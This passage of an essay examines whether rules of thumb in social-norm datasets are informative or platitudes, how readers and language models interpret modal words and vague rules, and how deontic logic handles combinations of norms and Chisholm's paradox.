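| It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores | Acceptable: it covers this case and others like it |

The acceptable rule excuses the narrator, while the vague one suggests that the narrator did something wrong. The researchers presumably mean this when they warn that a distant link can mislead.

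The paper describes this as the hardest of its guidelines to assess, and its examples support this. The main text offers "it is rude to be selfish" as a rule that generalises well, though it seems no more precise than "It's rude to be cheap". By the same standard, "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" may be too specific, because for the situation "my roommate ran the blender at 5am" it does little more than repeat the event and add "rude".

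The researchers also banned pairs of rules that invert each other, such as one against avoiding chores and one in favour of doing them, because they assume that an inversion rarely changes the meaning enough to be worth collecting. That assumption usually holds for duties but not for generous acts. It is kind to buy groceries for a neighbour who is short of money, but people who don't do so aren't necessarily unkind.

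Workers who split the rules into judgments and actions marked 2% of the rules as confusing, vague or low quality. This is weak evidence that the other 98% are informative, because a platitude can be clear. The paper's samples include "It's bad to smoke" and "It's bad to feel threatened". Workers could also label statements such as "It is nice to be tall" as "it is what it is", a category for statements that describe how things are rather than how to behave. Users of the corpus can filter these out, but Forbes and colleagues kept them in their experiments.

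### Two measures of what a rule adds

We need separate measures for whether a rule fits a situation and whether it helps anyone judge that situation. All the probabilities in this part are invented for illustration.

The first measure compares how likely a rule is for a given situation with how likely it is across all situations. With r for the rule and s for the situation:

fit = log2 [p(r | s) ÷ p(r)]

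The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the situation makes the rule twice as likely. Suppose people who read about the 5am blender have a 0.02 chance of writing that it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping, and people who read about a random situation have a 0.0001 chance. The blender makes this rule 200 times as likely, so the fit is 7.6 bits. "You should think of others before yourself" may also have a 0.02 chance for the blender, but a 0.01 chance for a random situation, so its fit is only 1 bit.

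The second measure is how much a rule reduces uncertainty about the verdict. If q is the probability that the act is wrong, the uncertainty is:

H(q) = −q × log2 q − (1 − q) × log2 (1 − q)

effect = H(q before reading the rule) − H(q after reading it)

A newcomer to the building may have no idea whether people there mind noise at dawn. For her, q is 0.5 and H is 1 bit, the maximum. After reading the rule about loud noises, she puts q at 0.9, and H falls to 0.47 bits. The rule therefore reduces her uncertainty about the verdict by 0.53 bits.

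| Situation and rule | Fit | Chance of "wrong", before and after | Effect on verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender at 5am: it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping | 7.6 bits | 50% and 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Blender at 5am: it's nice to have a smoothie for breakfast | 7.6 bits | 50% and 50% | 0 bits |
| Blender at 5am: you should think of others before yourself | 1 bit | 50% and 80% | 0.28 bits |
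| Killing a man for his watch: murder is wrong | 8.2 bits | 99.9% and 99.9% | 0 bits |

The smoothie rule fits the blender situation as closely as the noise rule does, since few other situations would prompt it, but it doesn't help the newcomer decide. "Murder is wrong" also fits its situation closely but tells the reader almost nothing new. Even if it made her completely certain, it would remove only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty, because she had almost none to begin with. A general rule can still be informative. "Think of others" fits nearly every situation, yet it can sway someone who had considered only her own breakfast.

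The second measure misses changes of mind that leave the reader equally uncertain. If a rule moves her from 90% "wrong" to 10% "wrong", her uncertainty is the same before and after, so the measured effect is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, gives 2.5 bits for this change and the same 0.53 bits as before for the newcomer. Neither version tests whether the rule is true, so a false rule such as "Neighbours love an early blender" would have as large an effect on anyone who believed it.

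### Relevance ratings

Forbes and colleagues did not compute either measure. They had people rate how relevant a rule was to a situation, on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Source of the rule | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random from the corpus | 1.25 |
| Retrieved from the most similar situation in the training data | 2.00 |
| Written by T5, a language model trained on the corpus | 2.78 |

The low score for randomly chosen rules is the best evidence here that the rules are not mostly platitudes. Their mean rating was 1.25, so at least three-quarters of the ratings must have been the lowest available. If the corpus consisted mainly of advice such as "be considerate", a random rule would often have suited the situation by chance. Most of the rules therefore seem to fit a limited range of situations.

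T5's score is harder to interpret. "It's rude to disturb people" is clearly relevant to the 5am blender and might deserve a 3, whether or not it tells anyone something new. When people grade a model's output on relevance, vague rules are unlikely to score badly because they are seldom irrelevant.

Some evidence suggests that models of that period leaned towards vagueness. In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) had models write a norm to explain why one action was acceptable and another was not. The researchers found in a pilot study that these norms were less specific than human-written ones. The share of word sequences that were unique within each set was also lower, at about 0.45 for the models' norms and 0.56 for the human ones. That share measures variety, though, so a large set of differently worded platitudes would also score well.

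People can also rate one set of norms as more relevant than another but less informative. *NormSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) collected separate ratings of relevance and insightfulness, from 1 to 5, for norms matched to conversations. Rules retrieved from the corpus of Forbes and colleagues averaged 3.8 on both scales. Norms that GPT-3 extracted from the conversations and then checked were rated slightly more relevant, at 3.9, but less insightful, at 3.5. These differences are small, and a better version of the method improved both scores. But which of these two sources ranks higher depends on whether a study reports relevance or insightfulness.

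### Testing rules against verdicts

A more direct test is to have a program judge an act with and without the rule. *Moral Stories* contains 12,000 short stories for this purpose. For each story, a crowd worker chose a norm from the corpus of Forbes and colleagues, then wrote a situation, a goal, and two actions that achieve the goal, one following the norm and one breaking it. In one story, James wants to tire out his energetic border collie, and the norm is that people should keep their pets on a leash. He can walk her on the leash for an hour or let her off it to run around. Someone who wasn't given the norm could easily think the second option kinder.

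Emelin and colleagues told the workers to avoid morally charged words such as "steal" when describing actions, so that the verdict would not already be in the verb. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify single actions as moral or immoral. Guessing would get 50%. They used three test sets, each made difficult in a different way:

| Information given to the classifier | Norms unlike those in training | Few telltale words | Two actions worded alike |
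|---|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| The action and the norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| The action, norm, situation and goal | 93% | 92% | 90% |

The norms eliminated between a third and a half of the errors, so they were more than platitudes, at least for this model and these stories.

The design favours the norms, however. Each story was written to illustrate its norm, and the researchers had excluded controversial and value-neutral rules. Workers also chose one norm out of three, so they could skip any that were too vague to inspire a plot. The study also didn't compare the norms with a platitude such as "be considerate". If a platitude had raised accuracy just as much, the specific norm would deserve less credit.

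*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) came close to making that comparison. It tested language models on 2,633 situations involving etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to say whether someone's conduct was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Sometimes they received a concrete rule of thumb, and sometimes only the country and an abstract value.

One of the situations shows how an abstract value can mislead. At a dinner party in Egypt, Michael finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The abstract value is respect and appreciation for the host's effort, which seems to count in his favour. But under the rule of thumb, a guest should leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation. The recorded answer is therefore that he acted unacceptably, even though he shares the value and departs from the rule only in how he expresses it.

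The best models were right 59% to 63% of the time with the value and the country. GPT-4 reached 87.6% with the rule of thumb, and a much smaller model, Mistral-7b-Instruct, reached 81.8%. GPT-4 had helped to write the test, which may have inflated its score, and all these models are now old. The researchers also acknowledge that the rule nearly gives away the answer. Still, the results show that a concrete rule can add a lot to a value that everyone already accepts. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) similarly found that more detailed versions of a Reddit forum's rules left fewer moderation decisions ambiguous.

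People gained much less from the rules. Given only the country and the value, graduate students from India, China and South Korea judged situations from their own countries correctly 91.6% of the time. Two other students, who were given the rule of thumb, scored 95.6% on a larger, worldwide set. The groups and questions differed, so the four-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the rule helped. But it makes sense that whether a rule is a platitude depends partly on the reader, since someone who grew up with a custom learns little from a sentence that would be new to a foreigner or a poorly informed program.

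A rule can apparently also push models towards a verdict when it has no bearing on the case. In situations that neither followed nor broke the rule provided, the best models averaged only 42%, while people scored 98%.

### Reversing the judgment

In *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, Lee and Goldwasser (2022) found almost no benefit from adding rules of thumb when predicting how each of 30 active Reddit users would judge people's conduct on r/AmItheAsshole. For most situations, the corpus contained rules supporting only one side, so they created rules for the other side by swapping the judgment and keeping the action. For example, "It is okay to not want to randomly make new friends", written about someone bothered at the gym, would become "It is not okay to not want to randomly make new friends".

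A model that used each person's earlier comments scored 60.8, compared with 48.8 for random guessing. Adding the rules raised the score to 61.1, which is too small a gain to mean much. But this was not a fair test of whether the rules are informative, because a program can use a set containing both a rule and its opposite to identify what a dispute is about, but not who is right. The program still has to work out which side a particular Reddit user would take.

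Swapping the judgment suggests a quick way to spot one sort of platitude, by asking whether anyone could sincerely believe the reversed rule. Some people think you should be friendly to strangers at the gym, so the original rule is open to disagreement. Nobody thinks murder is fine, so a rule against it is a platitude. The test is worse at catching vagueness, because someone could sincerely deny that it's rude to be cheap, and the original rule would still settle nothing about cashiers.

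### A test with newer models

In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write the norms that apply to a scenario, and gave its output to a second, smaller model that had to respond. They compared this with giving the second model norms retrieved from the first model's training data.

| Norms given to the second model | Answers reflecting the expected norm | Multiple-choice accuracy |
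|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Retrieved, by two methods | 50.9% and 49.1% | 93.9% and 93.8% |
| Written for the scenario | 76.8% | 97.7% |

The scores in the middle column come from open-ended questions about culturally sensitive situations. They exaggerate the value of the norms, since a model can score well by repeating what it was given. The multiple-choice questions, from a social studies test, come closer to testing judgment. But the model that wrote the norms had seen the answer options, so some of its norms may have hinted at the right one, even though it was told not to choose. The retrieved norms did not help on either task. Many of them were presumably sound but irrelevant, which suggests that a norm has to fit the scenario to improve the answer.

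Zhang and colleagues repeated the open-ended test with fourteen models of different sizes. The smallest models gained the most, as one would expect if the larger ones had already learned more of the norms.

### Restating a verdict and explaining it

Accuracy doesn't show whether a rule explains a verdict or only states it. A program given the rule "It's wrong to run a blender at 5am" will judge that case correctly, but the rule won't help it judge whether it's wrong to run a drill at midnight.

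Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, designed a measure for this problem. They start from a deliberately empty explanation that combines the question and the answer into one sentence. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the empty explanation is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They train one model to predict the answer from this sentence alone and another to predict it from the sentence plus the explanation under test. The score is the difference:

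REV = log p(answer | restatement, explanation) − log p(answer | restatement)

A positive score means the explanation supports the answer and adds something to the restatement. Zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it counts against the answer.

The restatement for the blender example, where the answer is "rude", would be "Running a blender at 5am is rude". Suppose the first model gives "rude" a probability of 0.6. Adding the rule "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" would leave the probability at 0.6, so the rule would score zero. If adding "It's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping" raised it to 0.9, that rule would score log2 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), or 0.58 bits. These numbers are invented too, but they show why the more general rule can be more informative. Someone who already knows that running a blender at 5am is rude learns from it that the reason is the noise and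 the people sleeping.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues tested the measure on four existing datasets of questions with explanations written by people. Average scores ranged from 1.39, for questions about how one quantity affects another, to 0.08, for explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. Many explanations in the lowest-scoring dataset only fill in a template such as "A implies B". So ordinary people asked for explanations sometimes write many empty ones.

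To check the measure, the researchers had crowd workers judge how much information was added by explanations from four sources for 230 commonsense questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did. Two older measures based on accuracy reversed two of the sources and gave high scores to the empty restatements.

REV has not settled the question for rules of thumb, because these datasets don't concern social norms. It also ignores whether an explanation is true, and can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer. That would be a serious fault in a measure of moral rules, since a prejudice can thoroughly explain a verdict.

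### Norms too obvious to mention

The best reply to the charge of platitude is that obvious norms are worth recording because people seldom write down what everyone they know already accepts. Forbes and colleagues describe social norms as unspoken rules, and a program that learns from text may see many complaints about particular neighbours but few statements that people like to sleep undisturbed. GPT-2's delighted response to the 5am blender showed what can happen when a model lacks such a norm.

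This reply is weaker now that language models seem to pick up many unspoken norms from ordinary text. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they predict such norms better than individual people do. For a large current model, the rule about loud noises probably has almost no effect on the verdict.

A norm that is obvious to one group may be unknown to another. Leaving food on the plate is good manners in one country and may offend the cook in another, and neither group has much reason to write its custom down. A written norm also gives people a standard for checking a program's conduct, whether or not the program needed the instruction.

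The reply defends "It is unacceptable to injure a person", which is obvious but could have been otherwise, and not "murder is wrong", which teaches nobody anything. Rules such as "It is bad to betray a friend" fall in between. "Betray" already condemns the act, so the rule is nearly empty without the situation about the friend who stole, and a program that stores the rule alone loses what made it informative.

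## Whether readers take the same norm from the same words

Two people can learn different norms from the same rule. Suppose a landlord posts the notice "Residents should not run a washing machine or a blender while people are asleep." One resident thinks washing machines are never allowed and applies "while people are asleep" only to the blender. Another takes "should" as advice. A third runs the blender at two in the afternoon while a baby next door naps, because he doesn't think the rule covers naps.

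Readers disagree about the washing machine because of the sentence's structure. They disagree about "should" over the force of a modal word, a word such as "may", "should" or "must" that marks an act as allowed, advisable or required. They disagree about the nap because of open texture, the lack of a settled boundary in an ordinary word's meaning.

| Source of ambiguity | Sentence | Label | Formula |
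|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Open | Hidden | Settled |
| Force of modal words | Open | Hidden | Settled |
| Open texture | Open | Hidden | Open |

The structure and force of the rule F(blend | early and others asleep) are unambiguous, but whoever applies it still has to decide whether the baby is one of the "others asleep". A coder can keep the word "rude" by adding a symbol for it, but the logic doesn't specify what is rude.

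A label has no wording to misread, but annotators may still have read the description they were labelling differently. For example, "I didn't wake my flatmate because I was angry" has two readings. One annotator may think the narrator let her oversleep out of anger, while another may think the narrator did wake her, but for some other reason. If both choose "bad", the data won't show that they judged different acts. If they choose different labels, a full count of the votes will show that they disagreed but not why.

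### What "or" and "not" apply to

The landlord's notice has at least two structures. With w for running a washing machine, b for blending, s for "people are asleep" and ∧ for "and", they are:

F(w | s) ∧ F(b | s)

F(w) ∧ F(b | s)

The first formula bans both machines while people are asleep, and the second bans the washing machine at all times. Sentences with "not" can also be ambiguous. "You may not run the blender" usually means that running the blender is not permitted, ¬P(b), but it can also mean that you are permitted not to run it, P(¬b). "Don't run the blender and the washing machine" could ban running either machine, or only running both together.

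Readers of the formulas can't confuse these meanings, but the writer has to choose one. This is probably one reason experts who separately formalise the same law produce such different rules.

People who read the symbols as English can also misunderstand them. If a flatmate says, "You may use the blender or the hand mixer", most listeners conclude that either is fine. In standard deontic logic, P(b ∨ m), with ∨ for "or", is true if at least one acceptable world contains blending or mixing, so it is true even if blending is forbidden, as long as mixing is allowed. To express what the listeners understood, a coder has to write P(b) ∧ P(m).

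*Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Alf Ross. By the logical definition, if you are obliged to pay tax, you are also obliged to pay tax or rob a bank, because you pay tax in every acceptable world. This sounds wrong in English because "or" after "ought to" suggests that you may choose either.

### How people read normative words

*"Must" people reason logically with "permission" in daily situations?* (Wong, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use normative words as logicians define them. The study recruited 150 native English speakers, 50 for each of three rounds. Participants saw a picture of eight students in which all, some or none wore a red tie, and rated on a seven-point scale how well a sentence such as "It is optional for students to wear a red tie" described it.

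| Term | Prediction from the logical definition | Ratings as more students wore red ties |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Agreement rises | Rose |
| Permitted | Agreement rises and is higher than for "obligatory" | Rose, and were generally higher |
| Optional | No disagreement at any number | Rose, then fell |
| Non-optional | Agreement only if all or none wear one | Closely followed "obligatory" |

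"Non-optional" is the exception. In the logical sense, an act is non-optional if it is either obligatory or forbidden, so a picture without a single red tie should fit. But participants treated the word almost as a synonym of "obligatory". Wong and colleagues suggest that this is a scalar implicature, an inference from a speaker's choice of a weaker word over a stronger one. Someone who meant "forbidden" would have said so. If a notice described silence before seven as non-optional, residents would probably all understand that they had to be quiet, and a coder who used the logical definition would misread the notice.

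The results also suggest that "permitted" should not be treated as "optional", which is how Olson's parser treats "may". Agreement with "optional" fell when nearly everyone wore a red tie, but agreement with "permitted" did not.

Wong and colleagues propose finer definitions than O, F and P provide. Their definitions depend on whether people praise, blame or don't react to someone who does an act, how they react to someone who omits it, and which of the two they prefer. An act is obligatory if omitting it brings blame and doing it brings praise, no reaction or less blame. "Preferable" also covers acts that bring praise when omitting them brings no reaction, such as buying groceries for a neighbour. Participants' ratings of "preferable" fell between those of "obligatory" and "permitted", as these definitions predict. Wong and colleagues also claim that "must" and "ought" have the same meaning,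 but that "must" normally comes from rules and laws and "ought" from moral judgment. The experiments did not test that claim.

The pictures limit what the study can show, because eight red ties could mean a strict uniform rule or just a fashion for red at a school with no rule. The ratings therefore show what conduct people associate with a word, which is only indirect evidence of what they think it requires. Sentence form also affected the ratings. Agreement with "released" and "exempted" fell steadily as the number of red ties grew, but agreement with "There is an exemption" first rose and then fell, perhaps because "there is" suggests that only some students have one.

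### How language models read "must" and "should"

Park and colleagues found that a single modal word could reverse a language model's judgment about whether a sentence expresses an obligation. They based their test sentences on two parts of ETHICS, one about duties and one about everyday conduct, with about 445 sentences in each. Each sentence had a version without a modal word, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", and a version with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They asked each model to consider the sentence's context and meaning and decide whether it was "deontic".

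For the everyday sentences, the models answered yes this often:

| Model | No modal word | Modal word | Negated modal word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemma-9B | 1% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen-7B | 2% | 88% | 92% |

The models made little distinction between strong and weak words. On average, the models answered yes to 86% of the everyday sentences with "must" and 79% with "should". Some models also missed duties stated without a modal word. GPT-4o answered yes to only 6% of the duty sentences without one, such as a sentence about a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing, but to 99% when a modal word was included.

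People also react to modal words, though apparently less strongly than GPT-4o. A hundred participants rated five sentences with and without "must" for how clearly the context implied an obligation. Their average rating for the everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The size of this difference is uncertain because the participants' scale ran from 1 to 5, which makes GPT-4o's score of 0.10 impossible on it.

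The question put to the models was also ambiguous. "Deontic" is a technical word, and a linguist might well apply it to "I must play with the boy's cars" because of its form, without believing that anyone has a duty to play with toy cars. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a third model almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without a modal word. Other models still answered yes more often when a modal word was present. So part of the effect comes from the ambiguous question, and part seems to be a real tendency to infer a duty from a modal word.

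Giving the models worked examples and asking them to reason reduced these errors. With no examples, the models answered yes to an average of 88% of the everyday sentences that contained modal words. This fell to 41% with two examples of obligations and two of non-obligations, and to 28% when the models were also told to reason. The average for the duty sentences stayed at about 95%, so the models had not simply started answering no to everything.

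But the examples also taught the models what the researchers count as an obligation. "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" counted as one and "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party" did not, though many hosts would disagree about the flowers. By the same standard, the blender norm might not count either, since it is also a matter of manners.

The effect also disappeared in a harder task, made up of 110 scenarios in which someone had an obligation and then met an obstacle. In one, a volunteer had promised to help at a food bank and had a family emergency that morning. Adding "must" made little difference to the models' answers about whether the person still had to comply. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. Anyone who uses a model to turn sentences into formulas risks getting O for every "should", including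 those that were only advice.

### Open texture

*H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language* (Bix, 1991) traces the idea of open texture from the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein to the legal philosopher Hart. Waismann used the term to mean that any word for things in the world could turn out to be vague. The word "blender", for example, may seem clear until somebody invents a silent blender that shakes the water pipes.

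Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a penumbra of uncertain ones, where judges have to use discretion. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, works through the case of a scooter. A court could count it as a vehicle and fine the driver, or decide that the rule doesn't cover scooters, and the reasoning would have the same structure either way.

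A formula has the same limitation. A program can derive that blending is forbidden from the premise "others asleep", but logic doesn't determine whether that premise is true when the only neighbour is half awake or the nearest sleeper is two floors up. A coder could write "someone is asleep within 20 metres" instead. Everyone would then get the same answer, but the rule would also forbid blending in old buildings where the walls are so thick that nobody five metres away can hear it.

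Hart thought that lawyers overestimated how uncertain rules are because they studied the hard cases that reach appeal courts. Data on social norms may overstate uncertainty for a similar reason. People post about their quarrels on r/AmItheAsshole, but few would post about something as uncontroversial as running a blender at noon.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller denied that the words of a rule could settle even the clear cases. He asked whether the park rule would exclude a working military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also asked whether a rule against sleeping in a railway station would cover a passenger who falls asleep while waiting for a late train. Schauer prefers the second example because a truck on a pedestal might no longer be a vehicle, while the passenger is asleep in the physiological sense.

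By that standard, "asleep" is fairly precise and "rude" is not. But readers can still disagree when every word is clear. Suppose it is early and the only neighbour is asleep but deaf, so the blender disturbs nobody. Someone who follows the norm's wording will forbid the smoothie, and someone who follows its purpose will allow it. A program that has only the formula can apply only the wording, so it will also forbid the smoothie.

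Schauer thinks Fuller was right that words and purposes can conflict but wrong to make meaning depend on each particular use. If it did, nobody could understand a new sentence. The truck example is troubling only because a truck is a vehicle, and nobody would think that a memorial bed of poppies breaks the rule. A community's practice fixes a word's meaning. In Schauer's example, umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently although they worked from the same rule book, and players in each league still knew what a strike was. Two blocks of flats could likewise have the same notice about noise "early in the morning" but different understandings of when morning starts, and nobody in either building would be confused.

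### A test with more detailed rules

*Escaping the Agreement Trap*, by Michael O'Herlihy and Rosa Català of Reddit, tested whether more detailed rules help when ordinary words leave cases undecided. It used 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit, a forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audited every decision three times, each time with a more detailed version of the same rules.

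The audit worked as follows:

1. The model received a post, the rules, and a decision to remove or approve the post.
2. It wrote out its reasoning and cited a rule.
3. It recorded whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. If so, the decision counted as ambiguous.
4. It rated the decision as clearly authorised, plausibly authorised or indefensible. The first two ratings counted as defensible.

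| Version of the rules | Ambiguous | Defensible | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% | 97.4% | 962 |
| Titles with short descriptions | 8.8% | 98.0% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% | 98.1% | 722 |

The ambiguous share fell by 10.8 percentage points, or about 4,000 decisions. The short descriptions accounted for 9.4 points, and the full text, which presumably took the moderators far more work, accounted for only another 1.4. This suggests that adding a sentence or two of explanation to a bare title makes a norm much clearer, but that a long list of special cases may add little.

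The effect was mostly in removals, where the ambiguous share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. A moderator can justify approving a post if it breaks no rule, but to justify removing one, they have to find a rule it breaks, which is hard when the rule is only a title such as "No questions seeking professional advice".

The researchers also compared two ways of scoring a moderation model. The first is F1, which measures agreement with human moderators by combining the share of the model's removals that moderators had also made with the share of the moderators' removals that the model made. The second is the share of the model's decisions that the auditor found defensible.

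| | Random sample | Sample with extra contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensible | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguous | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Posts the model wrongly approved, according to moderators, where approval was defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The researchers conclude that models lose points on agreement scores for decisions that the rules allow. That is probably right, but the gap between the scores exaggerates the problem. The defensible share includes posts that both the model and the moderators approved, and F1 leaves them out. The study reports 6,760 disagreements in the contested sample. If that count is complete, the model and the moderators agreed on about 66% of decisions, which is closer to the defensible share than the F1 of 54.3% is.

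"Defensible" is also an easy standard to meet, because both removal and approval can pass when a rule is ambiguous. This is why 97.4% of decisions were defensible even when the auditor had only the titles. A high score therefore shows that a decision fits some reasonable reading of the rules, but not that two readers would choose the same reading.

The auditor's own readings were unstable. The researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, with the randomness of its output set very low. In 23 of the cases, its most common rating came up in fewer than 600 runs.

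The main limitation is that a language model did the auditing, so the percentages measure ambiguity for that model. In one part of the study, the same model made the decisions and audited them. The researchers compared the audits with the judgments of 121 people on 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66, which is reasonable agreement on a small set. The researchers also work for the company whose rules they were assessing. Moderation rules differ from everyday norms in having an author, a written text and people whose job is to apply them, whereas the blender norm has no full version that anyone could look up.

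### Rewording and deliberate vagueness

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one did so in more than 85%.

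Telling all the models to interpret a rule in the same way, for example narrowly or according to its purpose, usually reduced disagreement. The researchers also had a model reword five of the most disputed rules. To test the rewording, they had a single model judge each case under twelve different instructions for interpreting rules, and treated each instruction as a separate reader. They measured disagreement in bits, where 0 means all readers agree and 1 means an even split.

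| Original rule | Reworded rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 to 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 to 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 to 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who reviewed the new versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But formulas make the change in the torture rule obvious: an obligation to oppose torture, O(oppose torture), has become a ban on promoting it, F(promote torture). A cake recipe complies with the new rule but arguably breaks the old one, since it does nothing to oppose torture. Readers probably agree more because the new rule is easier to satisfy. A landlord could similarly end arguments about what counts as "respecting your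 neighbours' sleep" by banning blenders before seven, but this would give tenants a different and much smaller duty.

O'Herlihy and Català defend vagueness as a deliberate choice. They argue that broad principles let moderators judge unforeseen situations and don't need constant rewriting, while very specific rules create loopholes. A ban on blenders, for example, permits a coffee grinder. Like them, He and colleagues accept that vagueness can be a reasonable trade-off, but think its value depends on the institutions around the rule. Courts have appeals and precedents to keep interpretations consistent, whereas a model that applies a vague principle during training has nothing comparable.

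Reddit's researchers propose a compromise, which the company had not put into use when they wrote. A program would decide cases only in communities where at least 90% of audited decisions are defensible and at most 15% are ambiguous, and people would decide the rest. In their data, the program would have handled 78.6% of decisions. A kitchen robot could follow a similar policy by refusing to blend at 5am and asking a resident whether to blend during the baby's nap.

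## Exceptions and combinations of norms

People can agree on what each norm in a collection means and still be unsure about a case that involves two of them. Drinking wine with dinner is acceptable, and so is driving home, but driving home after the wine is not. A machine that relies on stored norms will keep encountering such new combinations of familiar parts. Norms are compositional if the verdict on a combination follows from the entries for its parts by a fixed rule.

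### Adding up labels and sentences

No rule can determine the label of a combination of actions from the labels of the separate actions alone. Drinking coffee, drinking wine and driving each have the label "acceptable". Driving after coffee is also "acceptable", but driving after wine is "wrong". The rule would receive the same two labels in both cases and would have to return different answers.

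The program therefore needs either a label for every combination or some knowledge about alcohol. Labelling every combination is impractical, since 1,000 acts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A model such as Delphi can respond to added context, but it processes the whole description rather than combining labels.

The same problem arises with roles and circumstances. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is typically fine to drink soda while working, and typically fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working.

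A list of sentences has a similar gap. If it includes "It's OK to drink wine" and "It's OK to drive", a human reader won't conclude that it's OK to do both, because the reader knows that wine impairs driving. The list doesn't contain that knowledge. English can easily express the missing norm, "Don't drive after drinking", but someone has to notice that the combination matters before adding it.

### Adding up formulas

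Standard deontic logic does have fixed rules for combinations. With a and b for any two acts and ∧ for "and":

| Given | What follows about doing both | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P(a) and P(b) | Nothing | Wine and driving |
| O(a) and O(b) | O(a ∧ b) | If you must wash up and must be quiet, you must do both |
| F(a) | F(a ∧ b) | If you must not blend, you must not blend and thereby wake people in a fire |

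The rule for permissions correctly lets two acts be permitted separately but forbidden together. P(drink) requires an acceptable world with drinking, and P(drive) requires one with driving, but these can be different worlds. A coder can therefore add F(drink ∧ drive) without causing a contradiction.

Conditional norms can represent the waiter too. Suppose there are four possible worlds, and the first three are equally good:

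| World | Waiter | Working | Drinks soda | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | No | Yes | Yes | Best |
| w2 | Yes | Yes | No | Best |
| w3 | Yes | No | Yes | Best |
| w4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worse |

The best worlds in which someone is working are w1 and w2, and w1 contains soda, so P(soda | working) is true. The best worlds with a waiter are w2 and w3, and w3 contains soda, so P(soda | waiter) is true. But the best world with a working waiter is w2, which contains no soda, so F(soda | waiter ∧ working) is also true. The three norms are therefore consistent in this logic, but someone still has to add the third explicitly.

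The rule for prohibitions is the problematic one because it doesn't allow for exceptions. It correctly extends a ban on blending to blending at top speed, but the same reasoning also extends the ban to blending in an emergency. Defeasible rules exist largely to block this inference when there is an exception.

### Chisholm's puzzle

Some norms apply only because someone has broken another norm. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that these are surprisingly hard to formalise. Here is a version of his puzzle:

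1. You ought to visit your friend.
2. If you visit, you ought to tell her you are coming.
3. If you do not visit, you ought not to tell her you are coming.
4. You do not visit.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With v for visiting, t for telling her and → for "if … then", a natural translation is:

O(v)

O(v → t)

¬v → O(¬t)

¬v

In standard deontic logic, these formulas lead to a contradiction:

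1. You visit in every acceptable world, because O(v) is true.
2. In every acceptable world, you tell her if you visit, because O(v → t) is true.
3. So you tell her in every acceptable world, which makes O(t) true.
4. You do not in fact visit, so O(¬t) follows from the last two formulas. You therefore tell her in no acceptable world.
5. At least one world is acceptable, and in that world you would have to both tell her and not tell her.

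The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction from an example about apologising. It concludes that something must be wrong with the translation, the logic, or the intuition that the sentences are consistent.

The translation is the obvious suspect, because it treats the two "if" sentences differently. But Pigozzi and van der Torre show, with a similar example, that treating them alike doesn't work either:

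| "If you visit, tell her" | "If you don't visit, don't tell her" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(v → t) | ¬v → O(¬t) | Contradiction |
| O(v → t) | O(¬v → ¬t) | The norm against telling her follows from O(v) |
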